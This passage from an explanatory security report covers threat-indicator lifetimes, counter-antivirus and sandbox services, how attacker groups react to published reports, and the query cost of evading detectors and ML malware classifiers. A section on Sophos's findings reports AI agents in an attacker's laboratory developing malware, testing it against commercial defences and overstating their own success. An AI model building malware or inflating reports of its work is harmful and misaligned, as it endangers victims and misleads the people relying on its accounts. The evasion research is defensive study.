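If L is 10 days, a value chosen for illustration, about 90.5% of the remaining servers survive each day. After a 30-day delay, about 5% are left (0.905^30). The table compares this calculation with delays researchers have measured.

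| Delay (d) | Share still in use if L = 10 | Where a delay of about this length occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 90% | The fastest of Li and colleagues' scan feeds |
| 3 days | 74% | Slower scan feeds in the same study |
| 9 days | 41% | The slowest scan feed |
| 30 days | 5% | The time before a second paid vendor lists the same indicator |

Because the chance of abandonment does not depend on a server's age, a server still in use has another 10 days left on average. A list that arrives after one day therefore gives an average of about nine days of protection per indicator, and one that arrives after 30 days gives about half a day.

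The measured delays are shorter than the true ones because neither research team knew when the attacker had really started. Li and colleagues timed the scan feeds against the first appearance of each scanner in their monitored block. Bouwman and colleagues could time only the 44 indicators that both vendors eventually listed. In 16 of those cases the same vendor listed the indicator first, by 45 days on average.

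The formula also assumes that the feed lists the indicator, that the attacker would use the same server against this defender, and that attackers do not react to publication. Some attackers do change their servers after reading a report about themselves. Accounting for these conditions lowers the estimated chance of protection. Suppose a feed lists 10% of a group's servers, and the group uses half of its servers against more than one victim (both figures are invented). With a one-day delay, the chance that the feed lists a server that is still in use and might threaten another victim is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.90, or about 4.5%. Instant delivery would raise it only to 5%, so this defender would gain more from better coverage than from a faster feed.

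Recent measurements suggest that 10 days is a reasonable mean lifetime for one common type of server. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet* (2025) used daily scans of the whole internet in April to measure how long Cobalt Strike control servers stayed online, and found a mean of 11.2 days and a median of 5.0. An exponential distribution with that mean would have a median of 7.8 days, so real lifetimes are more uneven than the formula assumes, with many servers disappearing within days and a few lasting much longer.

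This changes the value of both fresh and old indicators. Suppose that 80% of servers last 3 days on average and the other 20% last 38 days, so the overall mean is still 10 days. After one day, about 77% remain instead of 90%, but after 30 days about 9% remain instead of 5%. Almost all of these are long-lived servers with 38 days left on average, so it is worth checking whether an old indicator is still active before deleting it.

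The Censys mean is too low because a month of scans cannot record a lifetime longer than a month. A server that does not answer a scan may also still be working. *BotScan* reports that control servers responded to some probes and not to others. Files and the servers that hold them can also have different lifetimes. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet Report* (2025) gives a median of three days for the contents of open directories, which are exposed folders on web servers, but the contents did not necessarily change when a directory dropped out of view and came back. Cobalt Strike's users include criminals and legitimate testers, so an espionage group's servers may have much longer or shorter lifetimes.

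Some indicators seem to last for years. Li and colleagues found that more than 40% of the entries in three feeds of malware servers had also been on those feeds two years earlier. Those servers may have stayed dangerous, or the maintainers may have kept outdated entries. One of the three feeds kept over 99% of its entries throughout the 2017–2018 study.

The delay d also varies during an attack campaign. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) tracked when vendors and open sources published indicators related to six software vulnerabilities. In several cases, they published few indicators at first, then many, then few again. A company attacked early therefore has few indicators to match against, and the target of a well-resourced group may well be attacked early.

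Sharing indicators can help defenders get them sooner. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a large community that formed during the COVID-19 pandemic to share indicators. When the community added domains to its blocklist, existing detection services had already identified 58.4% of them, but only 25.1% of those related to the pandemic. With many volunteers looking for the same kind of scam, the community apparently found domains that the usual services had not.

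### What Cohen's proof does and does not imply

In the 1980s the American computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. He defined a virus as a program that copies itself into other programs. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts. The program would spread if the detector classified it as harmless and do nothing if the detector classified it as a virus, so the detector would be wrong either way.

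The proof rules out only a detector that always gives an answer and is right about every conceivable program, so it does not show that antivirus software cannot work, as is sometimes thought. Nor does it establish how many errors a detector must make. A product could catch every virus anyone ever meets and still be consistent with the theorem if it were wrong about a contrived program that nobody has written. A detector can also answer "unknown" and leave the decision to a person. A company can avoid the problem by allowing only approved programs to run, if it can tolerate blocking harmless ones.

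Checking whether a file is identical to one on a list of hashes is a much easier problem, and Cohen's proof doesn't limit it. The proof also isn't a reason to replace signatures with machine learning, because a machine-learning detector is a program too and the same argument applies to it. An intruder who signs in with a stolen password may not use a virus at all. Persistent groups can evade signatures because signatures arrive late, their coverage is poor, and the attackers don't reuse things. Defenders can do something about at least the first two problems.

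### What signatures still do well

Attackers often reuse indicators. Paine and colleagues point out that even the most fragile one may reappear, so a defender who had it and did not block it may miss an easy chance to stop an attack. They also expect some hashes to last longer than others. The hash of a document used to trick one set of employees may be useless in the next campaign, but an attacker has less reason to change a program that runs later in the attack and never contacts the attacker's servers.

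Paine and colleagues' main example is APT33, a state-sponsored group that has attacked oil, government and manufacturing organisations and sometimes wipes its victims' computers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its industry partners shared a list of only 21 indicators, made up of hashes, email subject lines, addresses and domains. Paine and colleagues call such indicators an effective tool against the group but do not report how many intrusions the list stopped. They also say that, in their experience of protecting public bodies, regularly refreshed lists of Cobalt Strike servers disrupt attackers. Defenders can compile those lists by scanning the internet for servers that respond in a characteristic way, without waiting for a victim.

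Signatures are also cheap to run. A small supplier can install a list without employing an analyst, and its larger customers can send it the indicators they have found. The 14 professionals whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed cared more about saving analysts' time than about catching everything, and preferred small, carefully chosen lists to large ones with many false alarms. Exact hashes fit that preference because they produce almost no false alarms if the original file was malicious. Recorded Future recommends that a company that cannot match everything start with the most widely used malware families, where reuse is most likely.

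Delay matters least when an indicator is used to search old logs. An indicator that arrives after 30 days may have only a 5% chance of blocking anything, but it can still match a connection made on the first day if the company kept the record. After December 2020, companies could search their logs for the domain that the SolarWinds backdoor had contacted. A match meant that a machine had run the tampered update, but Microsoft saw no significant further activity on most such machines, so the company then had to look for an implant by other means. A company with only 90 days of logs could not have searched back to the spring, when the updates went out.

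The pump maker should therefore keep its blocking list separate from its search list. Addresses on the blocking list should expire, perhaps after 30 days unless somebody confirms that they are still active, because a hosting company may give an old address to a legitimate customer. Addresses can stay on the search list indefinitely, with the dates when the attacker is known to have used them, so that analysts can ignore matches from other periods.

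## Finding out what attackers can learn about a detector

The estimate of how long an indicator lasts assumed that attackers replace their servers without knowing who has listed them, but many attackers do find out what defenders can detect. They can pay a service to scan a file, upload it to a public scanner, test it against their own copy of the defender's product, read published reports, or watch how a victim reacts. A defender who knows which of these methods are available to an intruder can tell which detections the intruder has probably been able to practise against.

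### Private scanning services

A counter antivirus service checks a customer's file with many antivirus products and reports which of them detect it. Legitimate scanning services do this too, but they share the files with antivirus companies. Scan4you, which Ruslans Bondars ran from Latvia, promised not to share them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* says the service operated from at least 2009 until 2016 and had "at least thousands of users". One customer tested malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from American shops, which cost one retailer about $292 million. Another used the service while developing Citadel, which infected more than 11 million computers. The security firm Trend Micro began studying Scan4you in 2012 and was in close contact with the FBI from 2014, according to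 its *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted*. A jury convicted Bondars in May 2018.

The court put the losses at $20.5 billion. Neither that figure nor the retailer's bill measures how much the scanning helped, because some of the malware might have evaded detection even if it hadn't been tested first.

On 27 May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities took down AVCheck, which the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls one of the largest services of this kind. They also seized related sites that sold crypting, which disguises malware so that antivirus programs are less likely to recognise it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* reports that investigators made undercover purchases and linked the sites to known ransomware groups. The FBI connected one of the crypting sites to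 at least 37 other investigations in 29 of its field offices, according to court filings quoted in The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*. The filings give no such figure for AVCheck.

Criminals had used these sites for more than a decade, so at least some were running at the same time as Scan4you. Convicting Bondars therefore didn't leave malware authors without a scanner, and the 2025 seizure probably didn't either. The seizure may have made them more nervous, because the authorities obtained the service's database, including email addresses, as SecurityWeek reported, and the Dutch police put up a fake login page to warn its users. Malware authors can also afford crypting services, which cost between $15 and $1,000 according to The Record.

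The customers in these documents are criminals who bought a verdict on a file. That verdict doesn't show how a particular company's behavioural rules or security staff would respond once the file was running.

### Public analysis services

A sandbox runs a suspicious program on an isolated machine and records what it does. Anyone can submit files to several of these sandboxes, including Anubis. In *Needles in a Haystack* (2015), Graziano, Canali and colleagues searched Anubis's records for 1,271 file hashes from 12 well-known attack campaigns. For every campaign, somebody had submitted at least one of the files before the campaign became public. The gap ranged from one month for Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, to 44 months for the espionage program Regin. It was 43 months for APT1, and the median was 13 months.

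Graziano and colleagues say they cannot claim that the attackers were testing their malware, because the files were already circulating when they reached the sandbox. Large American universities had submitted several of the files, perhaps through automatic monitoring of their networks. Others came from home internet connections, which could belong to an attacker or to a worried victim.

A separate part of the study gives better evidence that malware authors use public sandboxes. The researchers removed bulk submissions and files that other sources had already seen, grouped near-identical files submitted within days of each other, and trained a classifier to recognise groups that looked like successive drafts by one author. It flagged 3,038 groups over six years. They checked 20 of these at random and found no mistakes, but a sample that small only shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than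 about 14% of the flagged groups were wrong. In more than 1,800 groups, a program contacted the network it had been submitted from, which a file captured by a researcher would rarely do.

Antivirus products recognised malware in 1,474 of the flagged groups. Many of the rest contained probes, small programs that only collect information about the machine they run on and send it out, so that whoever wrote them could study the detector. Symantec later found 228 files from the recognised groups on its customers' computers, on average 135 days after they were submitted to the sandbox. A defender watching the submissions could therefore have had months of warning. But much of this activity looks like ordinary crime, since most of the groups whose files contacted their submitters contained malware from well-known kits.

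In a follow-up using data from the network company Cisco, Graziano found that files from ten campaigns went an average of 458 days before anyone publicly linked them to their campaign. By then, security products had usually marked them as malicious under a generic name. He could not tell whether the people who had uploaded such files to VirusTotal, a public scanning service, were attackers or researchers. Most had uploaded files from several campaigns, which fits researchers better than attackers.

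An attacker who uploads a file to a public scanning service gives defenders a copy of it. Defenders who upload a file also take a risk, because an intruder who made it for a single victim may learn that the victim has found it. *Hide and Seek*, a conference talk by Dennesen and Siedlarz, two analysts at the security firm FireEye, describes a possible case. In July 2015 APT29, the Russian group later blamed for the SolarWinds intrusions, sent a deceptive email. Somebody submitted its malicious file to VirusTotal the next day, and within a week the files had disappeared from the server that hosted them. Researchers were probably probing that server too, so the upload may not have alerted the group.

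### Attackers' own laboratories

A group with money can install the defender's product and test its files against it without sending them to anyone. Sophos's *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a laboratory that the firm found in May 2026 on a rogue device in a customer's network. The attacker, which Sophos calls STAC6994, had about a dozen AI agents developing malware and testing it on virtual machines. One machine ran Sophos's protection and another ran CrowdStrike's. According to the report's opening letter, the attacker also tested against Microsoft's Windows Defender, but according to the detailed account, the remaining test machine had no EDR at all.

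The operation produced nearly 80 modules that tested more than 70 techniques. The agents claimed near-universal success against the products in their notes, but Sophos found that the evidence did not fully support this. Neither source is neutral, since Sophos's product was among those tested and the agents were reporting on their own work. An attacker's tests can evidently give wrong results, though these tools were useful enough that the same operator went on to deploy ransomware and steal data. Sophos says the agents shortened weeks of development to days, while people still reviewed the results.

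Sophos could examine this laboratory only because the attacker had left it on a customer's network. Most attackers presumably keep theirs on their own equipment, so the shortage of documented cases is weak evidence that such laboratories are rare.

Attackers can test a product in a laboratory to learn how it behaves as sold, but the laboratory doesn't reproduce a customer's own settings, its other sensors or the people who read its alerts. For example, the copies of the software that an attacker could buy don't include the pump maker's limit of 500 drawings an hour.

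### Published reports

In July 2020, British and Canadian agencies published a report on the methods of the SVR, the Russian intelligence service behind APT29 (The Washington Times, 2021). It covered WellMess and WellMail, malware the group had used against organisations developing COVID-19 vaccines. In May 2021, British and American agencies wrote in *Further TTPs associated with SVR cyber actors* (NCSC, 2021) that the SVR's operators "appear to have reacted to this report" by changing their methods. The operators had begun using Sliver, a freely available tool for testing defences. The agencies thought this was probably an attempt to keep access to organisations where WellMess or WellMail was already installed. The operators often used separate control servers for each Sliver victim, as they had in the SolarWinds intrusions.

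The agencies could see the order of events but had to infer the motive. CISA's *Russian SVR Activities Related to SolarWinds Compromise* (2021) instead summarises the advisory as saying that the SVR seemed to be responding to advisories from April 2021. The group would then have had to react, and the agencies to notice and publish, within about three weeks at most. The advisory's own account, which names the exposed malware, is more plausible.

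There is less evidence about how APT1 reacted to Mandiant's report of February 2013. Dennesen and Siedlarz say it caused a "major interruption" to APT1's operations but do not describe what stopped or for how long. *APT reports and OPSEC evolution* (Evron and Raz, 2016) suggests that other groups learned from the report. APT1 had registered different parts of its operation under the same name and email address, and the makers of Turla, a Russian espionage program, avoided such mistakes. But a careful group might have avoided them anyway, and Evron and Raz give no evidence that Turla's makers had read about APT1.

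Dennesen and Siedlarz compared how several other groups behaved after exposure:

| Group | What became public | What the group did next |
|---|---|---|
| FIN4, which stole information useful for trading shares | A report on 1 December 2014 | Appeared to shut down that month |
| The Mask, an espionage group | A blog post | Shut everything down within about four hours |
| APT3, an espionage group | A blog post on 23 June 2015 | Continued a day later with new emails and rebuilt malware |
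| APT12, an espionage group | A paper on its backdoor in June 2014 | Quickly changed its tools |
| APT28, which works for Russia | More than 20 reports in a year | Continued, and used five previously unknown flaws during 2015 |

They attribute the differences to incentives, since FIN4 chose its own targets and could stop, while APT28 was working to a government's requirements. The cases of groups shutting down are the least certain, because a group that disappeared from FireEye's view may have stopped or changed so much that FireEye no longer recognised it.

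Groups that keep operating after being exposed often change as little as they can. In May 2015, FireEye and Microsoft disrupted and publicised a method that the Chinese group APT17 used to hide the addresses of its control servers on a Microsoft website. By August, the group was using a version of its backdoor that relied on the same method but marked each hidden address with different words. A signature for the old words would have missed this version, but a rule describing the method might have caught it.

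Attackers seem to read what defenders publish. Within a day of a blog post about an APT28 campaign in July 2015, APT28 pointed one of its domains at the network of Trend Micro, a firm investigating the group. TechRadar's *What happens when we unmask the hackers?* mentions that the group behind the TRITON malware has also monitored public coverage.

### The victim's own network

An intruder already inside a network can read about its defences. NCSC warns that the SVR often targets administrators' mailboxes, probably to understand the network and get more passwords. Stolen documents, like those Warp Panda took from one victim, can also show which products a company runs and which activity its detection rules don't flag.

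Attackers can also learn from how a defender reacts. If a connection stops working an hour after an intruder first uses it, the intruder has learned something about the detector. How long the detector then remains useful depends partly on how many such tests the intruder can run. What an attacker learns can help the defender too. Evron and Raz mention a group called Hurricane Panda that noticed CrowdStrike's software on a network and backed away.

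### Telling which channels are open

A company will rarely see attackers test against its products, because they do it elsewhere. But it can ask what an outsider could learn about each detection it relies on.

| Channel | Assume it is open if | What the attacker still cannot see there |
|---|---|---|
| Private scanning services | The detection is part of a widely sold antivirus product | The company's own rules, and how its staff respond |
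| Public analysis services | They show the verdicts of the company's antivirus vendor, or its staff or software upload files to them | Detections that rely on events elsewhere in the company's network |
| Attackers' laboratories | An outsider could buy, try out or steal a copy of the product | Local settings and the company's other sensors |
| Published reports | The indicator or rule appears in a public document | Whether this company uses it |
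| The company's own network | A stolen account could read the rules, alerts or response plans | Whatever the company keeps on separate systems with separate accounts |

For the pump maker's antivirus program, the channels in the first three rows are all open. If the company also uses the May 2021 advisory's rules for detecting Sliver, it is relying on rules that the SVR has been able to read for more than five years. Only an intruder on the company's own network could learn about the drawing limit. To check whether that channel is open, somebody could sign in with an ordinary account, then with an administrator's, and search mailboxes and shared folders for the rule and the response plan. In this invented case, the search finds an email asking designers to stay under 500 drawings an hour to avoid triggering the alarm, and anyone who steals a designer's password can read it.

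The company should also check whether its email filter or any other security tool automatically uploads attachments to public services, because staff may not know that it does.

An attacker who could have tested against a detection may not have done so. The rules for Sliver will still catch criminals who use the tool unmodified, as well as legitimate testers. But the company's defence against a group like Warp Panda should not depend entirely on detections that the group could have tested against.

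### Whether to share a detection

Suppose the pump maker finds a new backdoor and a reliable way to detect it. Publishing the detection method would help other victims, but it would also show the intruder what to change. IBM's recap of a 2014 talk about APT1 calls this the "intelligence gain/loss" question.

The first reason to share is that threat feeds have poor coverage, so other victims may have no way to learn about the backdoor unless the pump maker tells somebody. Dennesen and Siedlarz observed that after a public report, security vendors rush to detect the activity and defenders are more likely to search their networks for it. A report can also change how a company interprets an alert it has already received. Many of the files Graziano studied had labels as generic as "Trojan Agent". A company that deleted such a file had no reason to think that a spy had sent it, or to look for a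 second backdoor.

Those who would withhold detections argue that publishing them makes defenders lose sight of the attacker. After the July 2020 report, anybody still looking only for WellMess would have missed an SVR operator who had switched to Sliver. Evron and Raz go further, arguing that public reports, as usually written, help attackers more than defenders by giving attackers free quality control. In their analysis, most of the content is about malware, which is of little use to network defenders, and the indicators soon expire. Reports often omit the attack routes, which are harder to change, and rarely give the attacker's objective, which would show defenders what to protect.

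Evron and Raz still want companies to disclose breaches, but sooner and with more information that other defenders can use. Their argument that current reports do more harm than good relies on examples and professional judgement, since nobody can observe what APT1 would have done if Mandiant had published nothing.

Whether to publish a detection or keep it secret depends heavily on how many victims the group has. Suppose a detection would work for 100 days if one company kept it secret but for only 10 days after publication (both figures are invented). Secrecy gives 100 company-days of protection. Publication gives 10 for each of the group's victims that installs the detection immediately, so it gives more protection if more than ten do. A busy ransomware crew may well have that many victims, but against a spy with five, publication would give at most 50 company-days, so secrecy looks better.

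That sum includes only the benefit of blocking. After the spy has abandoned the backdoor, the other four victims can still search their old logs and disks for it, and any of them might discover an intruder who would otherwise have stayed for months. For espionage, this is the stronger reason to share. Searching works only if the victims then look for whatever the intruder installed next, and if the backdoor has some feature in common across victims. The implants in the SolarWinds intrusions were designed to avoid having such a feature.

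### Compromises between sharing and secrecy

The most common compromise is to share with a limited group. Many such groups use the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels tell recipients how far they may share information, from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). Restricted sharing slows the attacker's learning but leaves out companies that belong to no group, often the small suppliers that intruders use to reach larger ones. The shared information also becomes less secret as more people join. The SVR reads administrators' email and has broken into Mimecast, an email security company, so a member's mailbox may not be a safe place for a list of detections.

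Security firms publish part of a report and sell the rest to customers. Evron and Raz dislike this because the public part often describes how the attackers deployed their tools, which interests other attackers, while most defenders never see the more useful paid part.

Another compromise is to delay publication until everyone can act together. Graziano notes that the company behind a detailed report has usually known about the campaign for a long time. In Operation SMN, in October 2014, a coalition targeted several of APT17's most valuable tools at once and published material to help victims find them. FireEye saw no new copy of one of those tools, HIKIT, on a victim's machine after 28 September, shortly before the public announcement. But APT17 kept using other tools, and by February 2015 it was consistently disguising one of them better. The coalition had expected the group to adapt and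 mainly wanted to make its work harder. Waiting harms victims who could have acted sooner, so a delay needs a purpose and an end date. American prosecutors applied for the AVCheck warrants on 15 May 2025, and the court unsealed the applications only after the seizure 12 days later.

Dennesen and Siedlarz would ask, before anything is published, how publication would affect victims and likely future targets, whether it would spoil a police investigation or later detection, how easily the attackers adapt, and how badly they want access to these targets. Exposure is more likely to disrupt a group with few tools and little ability to change, so the pump maker has a good case for publishing what it knows about a small criminal gang. If it suspects Warp Panda, it would do better to give the files and addresses to its security vendor and the national cyber agency first, and agree on a date for wider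 release.

The company can keep its limit of 500 drawings an hour secret in either case. The limit is based on how its own designers work, so publishing it would help an intruder but hardly help another company.

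## Calculating how many tries a fixed detector withstands

Even if the pump maker keeps its limit of 500 drawings an hour secret, an intruder on its network could look for the limit by copying at different speeds and seeing what happens. Simple arithmetic gives the number of tries this would take and the chance that nobody notices them. Researchers have worked out similar results for detectors that weigh many features at once.

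### Finding a hidden threshold

Imagine a detector that gives every event a score between 0 and 1,000 and raises an alert when the score is above a fixed threshold. The attacker doesn't know the threshold but can submit an event with any score and see whether it raises an alert. The most efficient query is the middle of the range, 500. If it passes, the threshold is 500 or higher, and if it raises an alert, the threshold is lower. Either answer halves the range, so n answers leave a range of

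1,000 ÷ 2^n

After 10 queries, the remaining range is just under one unit wide. Widening the initial range hardly helps the defender, since finding a threshold between 0 and a million to the same precision takes only 20 queries. The attacker may not need that precision. Four queries narrow the original range to 63 units, and an attacker who stays at the bottom of those 63 units loses very little by not knowing the exact threshold.

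Suppose each query carries a 5% chance (an invented figure) that somebody notices and investigates. The chance that n queries all go unnoticed is 0.95^n, which is about 81% for 4 queries, 60% for 10 and 8% for 50. The attacker would usually find this threshold before anyone noticed, but a search that needed 50 queries would usually fail.

This formula assumes that the outcome of each query is independent of the others. In practice, about half the queries in such a search raise alerts, and an analyst is more likely to react to the fifth alert from one account than to the first. The attacker also needs to know whether each query raised an alert, but can't tell from outside if analysts investigate quietly. However, an attacker who tests a commercial product in a private laboratory runs almost no risk of exposure, so 50 queries are as safe as 10.

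### If the threshold moves during the search

Suppose the threshold is 640. The attacker tries 500, which passes, then 750, which raises an alert, then 625, which passes. The threshold must be between 625 and 750. The defender then lowers it to 400. The attacker's remaining queries are all above 625, so they all raise alerts. The attacker concludes that the threshold is just above 625 and that 625 is safe, but 625 passed only because the attacker tried it before the change.

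To discover the mistake, the attacker has to repeat an old query and then search the range below 625, which takes up to 10 more queries. If it takes all 10, the total is 21 queries, and the chance that none is noticed is 34%.

If the defender had raised the threshold to 900 instead, the remaining queries would all have passed and the attacker would have settled just below 750, still safe from detection. Only tightening the threshold hurts the attacker, and as the pump maker's drawing limit showed, that causes more false alarms.

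Small, frequent movements of the threshold give less protection. If the threshold can shift by up to 20 units in either direction between queries, each answer halves the range of values it could have, but each shift adds 40 units to that range. The range stops shrinking at about 80 units. The attacker can stay below the bottom of it and lose only a little speed.

### A spammer and a filter that know each other

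Most detectors weigh many features, and an attacker can change some more easily than others. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described this as a game in which the attacker and the defender each try to do as well as possible. Its example was a naive Bayes spam filter, a common type that gives each word a weight according to how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate email. The filter adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total is too high.

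The spammer gains something when a message gets through but loses something with every change, because a heavily edited advertisement sells less. Since the score is a sum, each change lowers it by a known amount, and the loss from each change is also known. The spammer does best by making the set of changes that brings the score below the threshold with the smallest total loss, or by leaving the message alone if that loss would exceed the gain from getting it through.

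The filter's best response is to work backwards from each innocent-looking message, calculating which spam messages the spammer would have turned into it and how common those are. The filter blocks the message if it is more likely to be disguised spam than real email, after allowing for the greater harm of blocking real email.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both moves on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, it missed all 481. The filter that anticipated the spammer missed 93 and blocked no legitimate email. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the anticipating filter missed 164 and the ordinary filter missed 408.

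These results depend on strong assumptions. The spammer and the filter's designer know each other's costs and gains, the spammer knows every weight in the filter, and the designer knows exactly how the spammer chooses changes. The improved filter recovered almost all of the lost performance because it could predict every change. A company that guessed wrong about its attacker's costs would do worse.

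The game also did not settle when the players kept responding to each other. Once the filter had learned from disguised messages, it treated the innocent words the spammer had been adding as suspicious. The spammer stopped using them, so they looked innocent again, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Dalvi and colleagues proved that a stable pair of strategies exists in a simplified game where each change either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible. They expected that finding such a pair in the general game would take far too much computation.

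### How the number of queries grows

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the filter perfectly. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit others to see whether they pass. The attacker's goal is to find the smallest change that gets the blocked message through, or one nearly as small.

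They asked how the number of queries grows with the number of features. Polynomial growth stays below some fixed power of the number of features, such as its square, while exponential growth multiplies the number of queries with each added feature. With 100 features, the square is 10,000 queries, but doubling for every feature gives about 10^30, more than any attacker could make.

For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the spam filter does, Lowd and Meek proved that a polynomial number of queries is enough when the features can take any value. The effect of one feature doesn't depend on the others, so the attacker can measure the weights one at a time, each with a search much like the one for the hidden threshold. The attacker can then evade the classifier with the least effort by changing only the feature that lowers the score most per unit of effort.

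Features that are only present or absent, like words, are harder for the attacker because there is no range of values to halve. Lowd and Meek showed that even deciding whether a feature can affect the verdict belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is always fast. The attacker can still find a disguise that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided that all changes are equally hard to make. In the proof, the attacker starts with a message that passes and keeps reducing the number of changes in it. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes would do more to get the message past the detector than the two weakest changes in the current disguise combined. The attacker could replace those two with that one, so the process continues until the disguise has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

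Some detectors are harder to search. Lowd and Meek describe one that passes only two possible messages. An attacker who knows the less useful of the two can find the other only by luck or by trying every possible message. A company that allows only approved programs to run is close to this case.

Polynomial growth can still mean many queries. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and attacked them using lists of English words. With a list of 23,000 words, the median attack took 261,000 queries on one filter and 119,000 on the other. With 1,000 words chosen at random, the medians fell to 23,000 and 9,000. The disguises were usually within 17% of the smallest change that would have worked. But in 16% of the attempts on one filter and 28% on the other, the attack could not start because the researchers had limited which parts of the message it could change.

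An attacker can send 9,000 messages to a test account on a public email service. A team that sends a company three emails a month would need 250 years to send that many. For an even chance of going unnoticed through 9,000 queries, the risk of detection per query would have to be below about 1 in 13,000. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and expected that an attacker who knew the subject could succeed with far fewer queries.

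### Detectors with curved boundaries

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010; final version 2012) extended the result to detectors whose flagged or permitted region is convex. A convex region has no dents or holes, so a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. These detectors include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that draw a sphere around normal behaviour and flag everything outside.

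When the flagged region is convex and the attacker's cost is the total amount of change across all features, the proof is short. With D features, all the changes that cost C or less form a diamond-like shape with 2D corners, and each corner puts the whole change into one feature. If the detector flags every corner, it must also flag everything between them, because the region has no dents. The attacker can therefore learn from 2D queries whether any evasion costs C or less. Halving the range of possible costs does the rest, and the number of halvings is

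L = log₂( log₂(highest cost ÷ lowest cost) ÷ log₂(1 + ε) ), rounded up

where ε is the excess over the minimum cost that the attacker will accept. Take a detector with 100 features, an initial cost range of 1 to 1,000 and an attacker who will accept 10% above the minimum. L is then 7, and the attacker needs at most 2 × 100 × 7 = 1,400 queries. Nelson and colleagues found a method that scales better, but they also proved that every method needs at least 100 queries here in the worst case.

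An attacker can evade a detector without reconstructing it. Mapping the whole boundary of a convex region can take exponentially many queries, but finding one way past it that requires little change to the attack does not.

The theory is less alarming when the permitted region is the convex one, as with the sphere around normal behaviour. With Nelson and colleagues' method for this case, the number of queries grows roughly as the fifth power of D, the number of features. For 100 features that is on the order of 10 billion queries, so polynomial growth is of little practical help to an attacker.

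For some measures of cost, they proved that no method is efficient. If the flagged region is convex and cost is the straight-line distance from the original, getting within 10% of the minimum with 100 features takes at least 10^37 queries in the worst case. This bound applies only to attackers who insist on a nearly optimal result. If an attacker accepts double the minimum cost, the same formula gives 1.3 million queries. An attacker who accepts slightly more than ten times the minimum can use the 200 corners again.

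Nelson and colleagues assume that the detector stays fixed and always gives the same answer to the same query, that the attacker knows which features it uses, and that any combination of features is possible. They acknowledge that real attackers face noisy or missing answers. They leave open whether such a search would work against a detector that adapts to the queries. Lowd and Meek had earlier asked a similar question, whether knowledge of the current filter would help an attacker against future versions.

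They also ignore stealth, although one of their footnotes is useful to defenders. Every query in their method starts from the attack the intruder really wants to carry out, which makes the intruder's intentions easier to infer. A defender who records near misses together, instead of dismissing them one by one, may see what they have in common.

### Learned malware detectors

Many antivirus products use machine learning to decide whether a file is malicious, so researchers have tried to count how many queries it takes to get malware past such detectors. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment on Windows programs, whose file format is called PE. The researchers trained software to choose changes to a file by trial and error against a detector that answered only yes or no.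 With up to 10 changes per file, the software got between 10% and 24% of malware past the detector, depending on the kind of malware.

Choosing the changes at random worked for 9% to 23% of files. Each test used at most 200 files, so differences of one to three percentage points could easily be chance, and the software may have learned very little.

Anderson and colleagues chose changes that should not have affected what a program did, but when they ran ten of the altered files that had evaded detection, only eight worked. A broken file doesn't count as evasion, so if two in ten is typical, the evasion rate would be about 19% rather than 24%, though ten files are too few to be sure.

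Altering a picture is much easier than altering malware. An image is a grid of numbers, and if an attacker slightly changes the shade of a few pixels, the result is still an image. A malware detector usually converts a program into a list of features, such as which permissions it requests. Many different programs produce the same list, and some lists correspond to no working program. An attacker may therefore know exactly which list would pass but be unable to build a program that produces it. Adding a feature means adding code, and removing one may break what the malware was written to do.

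*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) set out this difference formally. It introduced the idea of side-effect features, which change as a by-product when an attacker alters something else in a program. It also proposed four conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the changes in practice, the program must still do what it did before, it should look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the changes must survive any cleaning the defender does before classifying the program. These conditions rule out many of the queries that Nelson and colleagues allow.

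Success rates did not stay low for long. *MERLIN* (2022) reported evasion rates of up to 74% against one learned detector for Windows files and 70% against a commercial antivirus product. More recent studies have also measured how few queries an attack needs. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on seven Android detectors of different designs. *DroidBreaker* (2026) reports attacks on an Android detector and a public scanning service, and *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) covers detectors of malicious network traffic.

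| Study | Setting | Query budget | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| McFadden and colleagues | Seven Android detectors, yes-or-no answers | 20 per file | 78.8% on average |
| *DroidBreaker* | One Android detector | 10 per file | 70% |
| *DroidBreaker* | A public scanning service | 10 per file | About half as many detections |
| *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack* | One traffic detector, yes-or-no answers | 200, 500 or 1,000 in total | 36%, 70% or 89% of its final success rate |

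McFadden and colleagues' attack used 7.4 queries per file on average. If every failure used all 20 allowed queries, the successes took about four, and at a 5% risk of detection per query, four queries would go unnoticed 81% of the time. But the limit covers only queries to the target. The researchers first practised the attack on a substitute detector, with no limit on queries. When the substitute had the same design, features and training period as the target, the success rate was 96.6%. Across all combinations of substitute and target, most of which differed in at least one of these, it was 78.8%. A company therefore gains some protection, but not a great deal, by using a detector unlike the ones attackers can practise on.

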